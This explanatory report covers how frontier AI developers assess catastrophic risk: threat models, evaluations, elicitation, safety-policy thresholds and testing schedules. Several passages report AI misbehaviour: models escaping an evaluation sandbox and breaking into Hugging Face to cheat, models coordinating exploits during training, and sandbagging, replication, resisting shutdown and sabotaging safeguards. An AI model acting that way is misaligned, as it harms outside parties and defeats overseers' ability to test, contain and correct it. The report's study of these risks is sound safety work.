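# Keeping Risk Assessment Ahead of Frontier AI: What to Test, When to Test It, and How Outsiders Judge Preparedness

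## What frontier risk assessment is and how it can fall behind

Frontier risk assessment means finding out whether a frontier AI model could contribute to a catastrophe and deciding which protections it needs before people use it. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Their developers do most of the assessing, with some help from independent evaluators and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. The dangers assessors look for include chemical and biological weapons, serious cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control.

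Risk assessment is necessary because developers train a model on large amounts of data, rather than programming its abilities directly, and then have to find out what it can do. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that developers cannot always predict which behaviors will emerge in a new model. Developers also cannot give the robust, quantified assurances against harmful behavior that engineers in older safety-critical industries often must provide.

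### One assessment from start to finish

For example, companies and researchers have studied for years the risk that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by the evaluation organization METR, argued that someone with enough expertise in biology could probably already build a dangerous one. Few people have that expertise, but a model could provide it to others and so increase the number of people able to cause a pandemic.

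Assessors turn this worry into a threat model, which is a specific account of who acts, what steps they take, and what the AI model adds. They want well-grounded answers about which parts of weapons production AI can enhance, for which weapons and actors, and by how much (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024). The answers depend heavily on the actor. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a ladder on which each actor already has some rungs, such as money, training, materials or a laboratory, and a model may supply some of the missing ones. Good advice on laboratory technique could help a trained group with a laboratory much more than a novice without one.

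The next step is the capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do when evaluators try to draw out its best performance. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give determined people without relevant expertise basic equipment and internet access, give half of them the model as well, tell them all to make and release a weapon, and count how many succeed. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes substitutes that range from close but expensive to distant but cheap. Participants can attempt laboratory work of similar difficulty with a harmless organism. Human experts can play the part of a future model over chat, which shows researchers where advice helps most and gives them material for quicker tests. At the cheap end, evaluators ask the model questions about biology.

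The choice of substitute can change the answer. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing a multistage procedure. The trial is closer to the threat model because it tested carrying out a procedure rather than writing one, but the models it used have since fallen well behind the frontier.

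A test result also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra training and computing time that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from cybersecurity. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common class of memory flaws. When other researchers built better software around the same model, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Success in a test therefore sets only a lower bound on what a model can do, and a model that fails may still have the ability. Tests can also overstate ability, since a model may have memorized the answers from its training data.

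The assessors then compare the evidence with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards or a stronger argument that the model is safe. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the documentation for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, describes the company's threshold for known weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

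No test score translates directly into that sentence. Most tests are much easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may not be dangerous either. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) suggested keeping in reserve some "limit evals", the hardest tests evaluators could in principle run. One would test whether the model can guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon.

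If the model is at or near the threshold, the developer has to choose safeguards. Some stop users from getting dangerous help by training the model to refuse, filtering questions and answers, and monitoring accounts. A red team then attacks the system to try to get past these safeguards. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can undo the training to refuse. According to METR, security against theft has to be strong before it is safe to build the model at all, and restrictions on use have to work before anyone deploys it, even inside the company.

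The last step is deciding whether to release the model, release it with restrictions, or hold it back. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections. Bengio and colleagues report that the company's tests had not shown that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but the company could not rule out that further testing would. OpenAI gave a similar reason that year when it applied its "High capability" safeguards to ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking. Anthropic took a blunter approach when it launched the more capable Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company blocked nearly all questions about biology and accepted that this would also turn away legitimate researchers.

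### If a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place

A conditional promise links the test to the safeguard. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain protections must be in place, and if they are not ready, the developer pauses. METR described this idea in September 2023, and Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy on it the same month. Policies of this type are now known as frontier safety policies.

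Much of the promise's appeal was that people could support it without agreeing on when, or whether, dangerous models would arrive. Someone who expected them within a year could support it, and so could someone who expected them never to arrive and therefore thought the promise would cost little more than the tests. Developers also avoided putting expensive protections on models that did not need them. A company that expected to reach the threshold in two years, for example, could work backward from that date and hire its security staff right away.

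All of this depends on testing for a dangerous ability before a model fully has it. Protections take months to build, and thieves can target the model as soon as its weights exist, so a developer that discovers the ability only once it is fully present won't have protections ready in time. Under the policies, developers therefore look for precursors, which are weaker abilities that should appear first, and leave a safety margin between the level of ability that triggers a warning and the level that is dangerous.

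Barnett and Thiergart think the assumptions behind this are unjustifiable. The gap between the precursor ability and the dangerous one may be smaller than expected, so that a model crosses it between two scheduled tests. Or one improvement in training may produce both abilities at once. The objection is serious, but less so for the biological example than for some others, because a developer that finds a finished model unexpectedly good at weapons work can still decline to release it, provided nobody has stolen it. Withholding release helps less when the fear is that a model will act against its developer's wishes, since training it and using it inside the company may already be dangerous.

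After two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) credited its policy with forcing it to develop better filters, but reported that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had anticipated. Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the company could not tell whether the models had crossed them. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but a developer has a weak case for action when it is unsure whether its model has crossed one.

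The policies began as voluntary pledges. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies similar to Anthropic's within months, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish their own. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require by law that frontier developers write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

### Three ways of falling behind

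Tests can stop measuring risk as models improve. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly and easily, which is known as saturation. The company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, and the tests were never hard enough to show that it is high. By August 2026, according to the investor news service Webull, Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed the threshold for help with chemical or biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes even hard tests less trustworthy.

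Safeguards can arrive late or leave gaps even when tests have identified the danger. Anthropic had its biological filters in May 2025, but for about eleven months they did not run on its contractors' conversations with the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of those conversations at 133 million. Anthropic said it found no evidence of misuse. Other safeguards do not exist yet. Anthropic's 2026 review cites a judgment by the research organization RAND that security able to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

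Staff and time can also run out. The most informative biology experiments need laboratories, recruits and months of work. Anthropic supported one such trial and found that more powerful models are available by the time studies of this kind finish. The developer may therefore have to make decisions about a new model using evidence from an older one, even if the experiment is sound and the safeguards are ready.

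These failures need different remedies. Making a test harder won't help if someone forgot to switch on a filter, and enlarging the security team won't shorten a laboratory trial. But the failures also make one another worse. Once the quick tests saturate, only slow ones can settle the question, and those take the most staff.

### The evaluation gap

Two of these problems are now both called the "evals gap." Apollo Research, which tests models for governments and developers, used the phrase in *The Evals Gap* (2024) for a shortage of evaluations. It argued that rigorous statements about safety could require more and better evaluations than are available. Existing tests covered only a few of the possible threats in each area and worked as spot checks. A single good set of tests could take a small research team several months, and running it was often only about a tenth of the total effort.

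Apollo's example was SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real software problems that developers often used as a rough measure of how well a model could work on its own. Researchers later found that many of the problems were badly specified or impossible to solve, and skilled engineers had to check them by hand to produce a usable version. Apollo expected the shortage to grow because more capable models have more uses to cover, and each use takes a more elaborate test. Apollo builds evaluations itself, and its account of coverage rests on conversations within the field, not a systematic survey, but its point that evaluations require skilled labor is hard to dispute.

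Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" in a different sense, to mean that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. They give three reasons. First, many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, as when a model finds shortcuts through multiple-choice questions. Second, even good measurements may not carry over to real use. In one study, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Third, no set of tests can cover every way a model might fail once millions of people are using it.

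Because of this gap, tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues describe tests that overstated ability, including a case where an AI agent wrote working code that still needed a lot of human repair. They also report that outsiders got more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had found. Someone assessing how much a model could help with weapons therefore cannot correct for the gap by simply raising or lowering every score.

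More money and people would reduce Apollo's shortage but would not by themselves close the gap that Bengio and colleagues describe. A developer could double the number of biology questions it uses and still learn little more about what a novice can do in a laboratory.

### Preparedness

So far the object of assessment has been a model, which is safe, in the sense used here, if it is acceptably unlikely to cause serious harm with its present safeguards and in its present use. Preparedness, by contrast, is an institution's ability to notice a dangerous capability in time, decide what to do about it, and have working protections ready, for both its current models and the ones it will build next. METR had a similar idea when it first described scaling policies, which were supposed to specify what level of capability a developer "is prepared to handle safely" with its current protective measures.

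A company can have safe models without being prepared for dangerous ones. If its models are too weak to help anyone with a weapon, they are safe in that respect even if the company employs no biologists and has no plan, but its next training run may change that. A well-prepared company may also have a dangerous model that it keeps secure.

An incident in July 2026 shows why the institution needs to be assessed separately from its models. OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to obtain information that helped them cheat on the test. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, there had been a warning weeks earlier, when models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits. OpenAI noticed after this caused an outage, patched the immediate flaws and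 resumed training. Within days the agents had recreated their communication channel, which they later used in the attack. OpenAI could have learned more about the models from a more accurate test of their hacking ability, but such a test would not have shown how the company would respond to an outage.

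## Choosing which dangers to assess

People have proposed many ways AI could do harm, from biased hiring to engineered pandemics. No company can build tests, thresholds and safeguards for all of them, so each frontier safety policy covers only a short list. Biological weapons are on every major developer's list, but the lists differ on nuclear weapons, hacking and manipulation. A danger that a company leaves out usually has no capability threshold, so test results about it can't trigger a promised safeguard or delay a release.

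### OpenAI's five criteria

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company gives a capability full attention if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI drew partly on an earlier Meta framework for these five criteria.

A risk is plausible if OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm. A novice building a biological weapon with a model's advice meets this criterion because assessors can describe and debate each step. For a general worry that AI will destabilize society to qualify, someone would first have to explain the steps by which that would happen.

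A risk is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations of abilities that "closely track" the potential for harm. Even biological risk, the best studied, meets this standard imperfectly, because quick tests of biological knowledge track the danger only loosely. Anthropic found this when its models began to pass most of those tests.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberattack that shut a few hospitals and killed a dozen patients would fall far short of that threshold. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

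A harm meets the fourth criterion, net new, if it was not already possible without frontier AI, using tools available in about 2021. This depends on who does the harm, on what scale and at what cost. Governments have made biological weapons before, for example, but an undergraduate making one with a model's help would be new. The fixed date matters because, if OpenAI compared each model with the one before, each step might look too small to count as new, even though the steps together could lead to a dangerous ability.

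Finally, the harm must be felt immediately, or be inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy it. The release of a contagious pathogen could meet both conditions. This criterion tends to exclude harms that build up slowly and that people could correct along the way. It is the hardest of the five to apply, because some slow harms are difficult to reverse and people may disagree for years about whether a remedy is feasible.

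The criteria leave room for judgment. Even when OpenAI finds a real risk of severe harm, it says only that it "may decide" to monitor the capability. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews and approves the threat models. It also recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

### Tracked and Research Categories

OpenAI puts capabilities that meet all five criteria into three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company tests for these capabilities before each major deployment and sets two thresholds in each category. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent and needs safeguards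 during development as well.

In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without a person. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help.

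Self-improvement needs a different kind of threshold because its first effects appear inside the company. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. OpenAI tracks this capability because a rapid acceleration in AI research could be hard to follow and might produce new dangers faster than the company's oversight could catch them.

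The Research Categories contain capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. OpenAI lists five:

- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without a person directing it.
- Sandbagging is performing differently in a safety test than in real conditions, which makes the test misleading.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation means surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources.
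- Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers and planting weaknesses in safety code.
- Nuclear and radiological capabilities could help someone make a nuclear weapon or a radiological one.

Some of these five need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others may do no direct harm but could defeat the protections against a tracked danger. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and evaluations for all of them, and to publish summaries where feasible. A few already have practical consequences. For example, if OpenAI suspects sandbagging, it can base its decision on a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

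In its 2025 revision, OpenAI split its old category of model autonomy into three parts and tracked only one of them, self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities down to the research category and removed persuasion from the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the clearer categories and the attention to replication and evasion of safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns.

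When OpenAI published this version in April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a revision in August 2026, after the company found signs that its forthcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the revision was under way. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical threshold, and it still directed readers to the April 2025 framework.

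### A second list for regulators

By then OpenAI had a second list, in the *Frontier Governance Framework* it published in May 2026. The framework explains how OpenAI meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

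The new document has a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. The framework's corresponding figures are thousands of deaths or serious injuries and hundreds of billions of dollars.

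OpenAI's capability thresholds did not fall as much as its bar for harm. It sorts models into three tiers for cyber and weapons risks. The second and third weapons tiers repeat the High and Critical thresholds for biology and chemistry almost word for word, and the cyber tiers also follow the older text closely. A novice who can make a known pathogen might kill 60 people or many thousands, so the same ability can fit either definition of harm. The change in figures therefore affects which dangers OpenAI assesses more than it affects when a model reaches a threshold.

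The four categories in the new framework are the four systemic risks specified in the EU Code:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks cover both attacks and accidents.
- Cyber offense means large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical systems.
- Harmful manipulation means the strategic distortion of human behavior, for example through influence operations or election interference.
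- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

OpenAI's definition of loss of control also includes any autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. OpenAI has thus restored two dangers that it had removed from its list or demoted a year earlier. But it still lacks developed threat models for the nuclear category, and it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory".

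### What the other developers assess

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, names four threat models. It leaves the criteria for choosing them to Anthropic's Risk Reports, which set out the company's evidence and overall assessment every three to six months. The first threat model is help with known chemical or biological weapons, and its threshold was the example in the previous section.

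The next danger is new chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Today, a team trying to develop one would probably have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist for a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from top programs.

The third threat is a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, working in a high-stakes setting. The threshold applies when a model has at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge, and people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic thinks the most likely setting in the near term is an AI company, where a model could sabotage the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety.

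The last threat is automated research in fields where very fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, but for now it tests only AI research. It gives three reasons: the work probably suits the models' current strengths, it is "more tractable to assess" than work in other fields, and faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other threats. The third reason would justify starting with AI research even if it were hard to measure. The second is a matter of convenience, and evaluations of AI research could miss a model that became able to speed up weapons development first.

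Anthropic's voluntary policy does not include cyberattacks among its four threat models. But when Anthropic (2026) proposed legal duties for frontier developers in June, it listed offensive cyber operations as one of four risks that companies should have to test for. The lists differ partly because the voluntary policy covers only the worst outcomes, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. Anthropic says that separate documents deal with legal requirements the policy does not cover.

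Google DeepMind organizes its *Frontier Safety Framework* around critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes protective measures. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an account of the April 2026 version, the levels cover two broad types of risk. The first is misuse, which includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The second combines machine-learning research with misalignment, because a model that can speed up AI research would probably also take part in developing other models, where it could do damage without anyone directing it. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company therefore reviews the safety case for large internal uses of such models as well as for external launches.

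The April 2026 version also added tracked capability levels in some areas to catch less extreme risks earlier. These are lower warning levels within an area of danger, unlike OpenAI's similarly named Tracked Categories, which are whole areas of danger.

Meta has the shortest list. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta added the section on loss of control when it replaced its original framework.

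| Framework | Chemical and biological | Nuclear and radiological | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Misalignment or loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Tracked | Research | Tracked | Tracked | Partly, as research | Removed in 2025 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes, threat models unfinished | Yes | Within loss of control | Yes, mostly exploratory | Yes, exploratory |
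| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Yes, two thresholds | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with AI research | Yes |
| Meta, version 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Not a separate area | Yes | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a separate risk | Yes | Yes |

A "no" means only that the danger is not one of the framework's main headings. The company may still work on it elsewhere. For instance, Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, but Axios reported that the company had found evidence of its models breaching real systems during evaluations.

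The lists have also changed quickly. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating autonomous replication as an automatic trigger for stronger protections because it decided that the ability was not dangerous enough at the level it had first chosen. Six months later OpenAI made the same ability a research category. Since then Google DeepMind has expanded its treatment of models that resist control, and Meta has added the subject. An assessor who compares a company's results over several years therefore has to check that the company was testing for the same dangers throughout.

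### Should a danger have to be measurable?

OpenAI's most disputable criterion is that a danger must be measurable. A danger may be hard to measure because it is unfamiliar, because the evidence is secret, or because nobody has funded the research, but none of these reasons makes it less likely to kill people. If companies give the most attention to dangers they can already test for, neglected dangers may stay neglected because no good tests for them exist.

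OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks out of the group of dangers that have thresholds at least partly because the evidence is secret, but secrecy makes neither of them less dangerous. The company explained that it could not fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also pointed out that a would-be bomb maker faces large physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material, which are a good reason to think a chatbot's advice would matter less. OpenAI judged nuclear risks to be probably much more severe than radiological ones, and promised to prioritize research on the nuclear ones.

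Autonomy is a harder case. In 2025, OpenAI left long-range autonomy and autonomous replication among its Research Categories because their threat models were not mature enough. In July 2026, as described in the previous section, its models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. Cybersecurity was a Tracked Category, and OpenAI was testing for it at the time. But it had not given the same status to the risk that models would carry out a long attack on their own initiative and get around the controls meant to contain them. That risk comes close to its descriptions of long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. Nobody can know whether thresholds for those abilities would have prevented the attack. Afterward, OpenAI said it needed an approach broader than its current framework, and it began to require stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training.

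The reply to the objection is that a threshold cannot constrain a company if nobody can test whether a model has crossed it. Suppose a company promised to halt development if a model became too manipulative, but had no way to measure manipulation. Executives who wanted to release the model could say it was below the threshold, critics could say it was above, and no test could settle the disagreement. The company might also divert staff from tests that worked to writing reports about a danger they could not assess. On this view, such dangers belong in the Research Categories, because OpenAI commits to working on them there without claiming to have a usable threshold already.

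OpenAI's second framework gives the reply some support. It lists manipulation as a risk but has no tiers for it. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks, while its approach to assessing manipulation is at an early stage. Listing manipulation has not yet led to a test that could stop a release.

Google DeepMind's experience, however, suggests that whether a danger can be measured depends partly on how much a company is willing to spend on measuring it. In September 2025 the company added a critical capability level for manipulation, building on its earlier research into how models manipulate people. A representative told Axios that it had developed a new set of evaluations for this danger, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

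The reply justifies not setting precise thresholds for a danger that can't yet be tested, but it doesn't justify giving that danger less money or fewer people. Whether the Research Categories solve this problem depends on the work OpenAI does on them, and it promises periodic reviews without setting deadlines or a minimum effort. More than 16 months after OpenAI created the categories, the framework it was applying to Astra still listed the same five. The arrangement would be more convincing if OpenAI had to either produce a credible evaluation by a set date or explain publicly why it could not.

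Companies can also base thresholds on how a model is deployed instead of how it performs on tests. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends partly on how heavily people rely on a model and what the model can access. The company can check both in its own records, even if it has no reliable test of the model's intentions. The same approach could work for other dangers where evidence about capability is poor but companies can observe the conditions for harm.

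### The case of persuasion

OpenAI gave reasons other than difficulty of measurement for dropping persuasion from its framework. It said that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, and pointed to the framework's specific definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems needed solutions across society. For example, it was supporting technical standards and state legislation that would help people trace where AI-made content came from.

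OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and into its other policies. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes these as the rules for its models' behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. OpenAI did not make persuasion a Research Category, which would have committed the company to further work on threat models and evaluations under the framework.

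Excluding persuasion is easiest to defend on grounds of severity. It is hard to trace a path from a persuasive chatbot to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and people can often answer a misleading campaign before its effects become permanent. The net-new criterion gives a weaker reason for the exclusion. People have always tried to persuade one another, but a human canvasser can talk to only so many people in a day. A model that was as persuasive as a canvasser and cheap to copy could be net new in both scale and cost.

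Google DeepMind includes manipulation because it frames the harm differently. Flynn and colleagues describe a model that could be misused to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in specific high-stakes situations, reasonably resulting in additional "expected harm at severe scale." Expected harm accounts for probability, so a modest chance of a very large harm can count even when nobody can say which conversation would cause it. OpenAI's criteria favor harms with an identifiable path and an immediate or irreversible outcome. Persuasion experiments alone would not settle this disagreement, because the companies differ on what kind of harm a safety framework should cover.

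They also differ on when to look for manipulation. In its 2026 framework, OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing a model beforehand. That is reasonable for influence operations, because investigators can look for groups of accounts working together, which no test of a model in isolation would reveal. But monitoring begins after people have access to the model, and OpenAI has no capability threshold for persuasion that would require it to delay release if the model turned out to be far more persuasive than expected.

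## Setting the testing schedule and the safety margin

Once a developer has chosen which dangers to test for, it has to decide when to test. A model can gain abilities during training, or later when engineers give it better tools or instructions, so test results go out of date. The schedule limits how old a result can get. The safety margin has to cover the abilities a model could gain between tests, so that a model that passes today is still safe at the next test. The margin needs to be wider when tests are further apart or progress is faster.

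### What starts a new round of tests

Developers use four main triggers for testing: a rise in training compute, a scheduled date, a public release, and heavy internal use of a model.

Anthropic's compute trigger was based on effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more computing power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a fourfold increase in effective compute as a new model performing as well on relevant tasks as the older one would have with four times the training compute.

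Better elicitation can also make an existing model more capable without a large new training run. Anthropic had no metric for the combined effect of such improvements, so it used elapsed time as a proxy and tested again after enough months had passed.

Only the compute trigger comes sooner when progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) illustrates a normal year with threefold improvements in both compute and algorithmic efficiency, so effective compute rises ninefold. At that pace, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so a six-month calendar trigger would come first. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would rise 81-fold a year. The fourfold rise would then take less than four months, and the compute trigger would come first.

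A release trigger keeps untested models away from the public, but it does not limit how long a company can train and use a model privately. This matters because models can be dangerous before release. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's models coordinated exploits during training. Triggers based on internal use are meant to cover such cases.

### Anthropic's schedule since 2023

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute and at least every three months. It also set a sixfold safety margin, so a model that passed should have stayed below the dangerous level even after a further sixfold rise. If a model only just passed, a fourfold rise before its next test would leave a margin of 1.5 times. At the ninefold yearly pace, that margin would last just over two months.

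A year later, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to these rules. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one risk area, the company had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. It explained that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", and that it had relied instead on rough predictions and its observations.

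Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. The three days hardly mattered, and the company had used them to improve its elicitation. The problem with the margin was more serious, because without one, a passed test shows only that the model was safe at the time of the test. In its defense, Anthropic said that capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, and that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

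The October 2024 policy kept the fourfold trigger but extended the calendar interval to six months. Anthropic had found that testing every three months led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones. The policy also dropped the sixfold margin and asked for informal estimates of how much a model might improve before the next round. Ideally, testing and the decision that followed would take about a month. If a model was just below a threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further scaling to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger protections were in place.

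These rules were easier to follow than the old ones, but harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can see that a company has missed a three-month deadline or failed to show a sixfold margin, but a company breaks no rule if its informal forecast turns out too low.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its deadlines now apply to publishing analyses of risk. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The information in one report can therefore be seven months old when the next one comes out.

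Off-cycle updates cover part of that gap. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The 30 days start when the company reaches that conclusion, no matter how long staff have already been using the model.

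### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties testing to deployment. It covers frontier models the company plans to release. It also covers significant agents that only OpenAI's staff will use, if they represent a substantial increase in capability. A major change to an existing model's deployment, such as letting customers fine-tune it, can also require a new assessment.

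Google DeepMind's reviews also cover external launches and some large internal uses. Its lower warning levels partly serve as a safety margin, because a model should reach them before a critical capability level.

| Policy | What calls for tests or a new analysis | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months | Sixfold in effective compute |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months | Informal forecast |
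| Anthropic, 2026 | Three to six months between Risk Reports; updates for much more capable releases and riskier internal models | No fixed multiple |
| OpenAI | Major releases, significant internal agents, major changes in deployment | No fixed multiple |
| Google DeepMind | External launches and some large internal uses | Lower warning levels in some areas |

### Time horizons

To decide how wide its safety margin should be, a company needs to estimate how fast models are improving. One common measure is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

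METR, which developed the measure, pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*a*), where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *a* sets how steeply the curve falls. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, *t*/*h* is 1 and the chance is one half.

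Success rates vary among tasks of that length, so a model won't necessarily succeed half the time on each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster.

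The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons differ widely from field to field. A two-hour horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence of how much a model could help someone in a biology laboratory.

The 2025 paper found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models at the time, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the estimates using a larger set of tasks. The doubling time since 2019 was still a little under seven months (196 days), but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161 days) and 89 days for models released since 2024.

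Part of this apparent speed-up came from the change of tasks, since the older set gave 165 and 109 days for the same two periods. METR also warns that its measurements become unreliable above 16 hours. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described capabilities as getting harder to measure.

### How far models can improve in ten months

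Suppose a company tests its models every six months, takes one month to analyze the results and needs three months to install new safeguards. In the worst case, a model crosses the dangerous level just after passing a test. The next test comes six months later, the analysis takes another month and the safeguards take three more, so they are ready ten months after the crossing.

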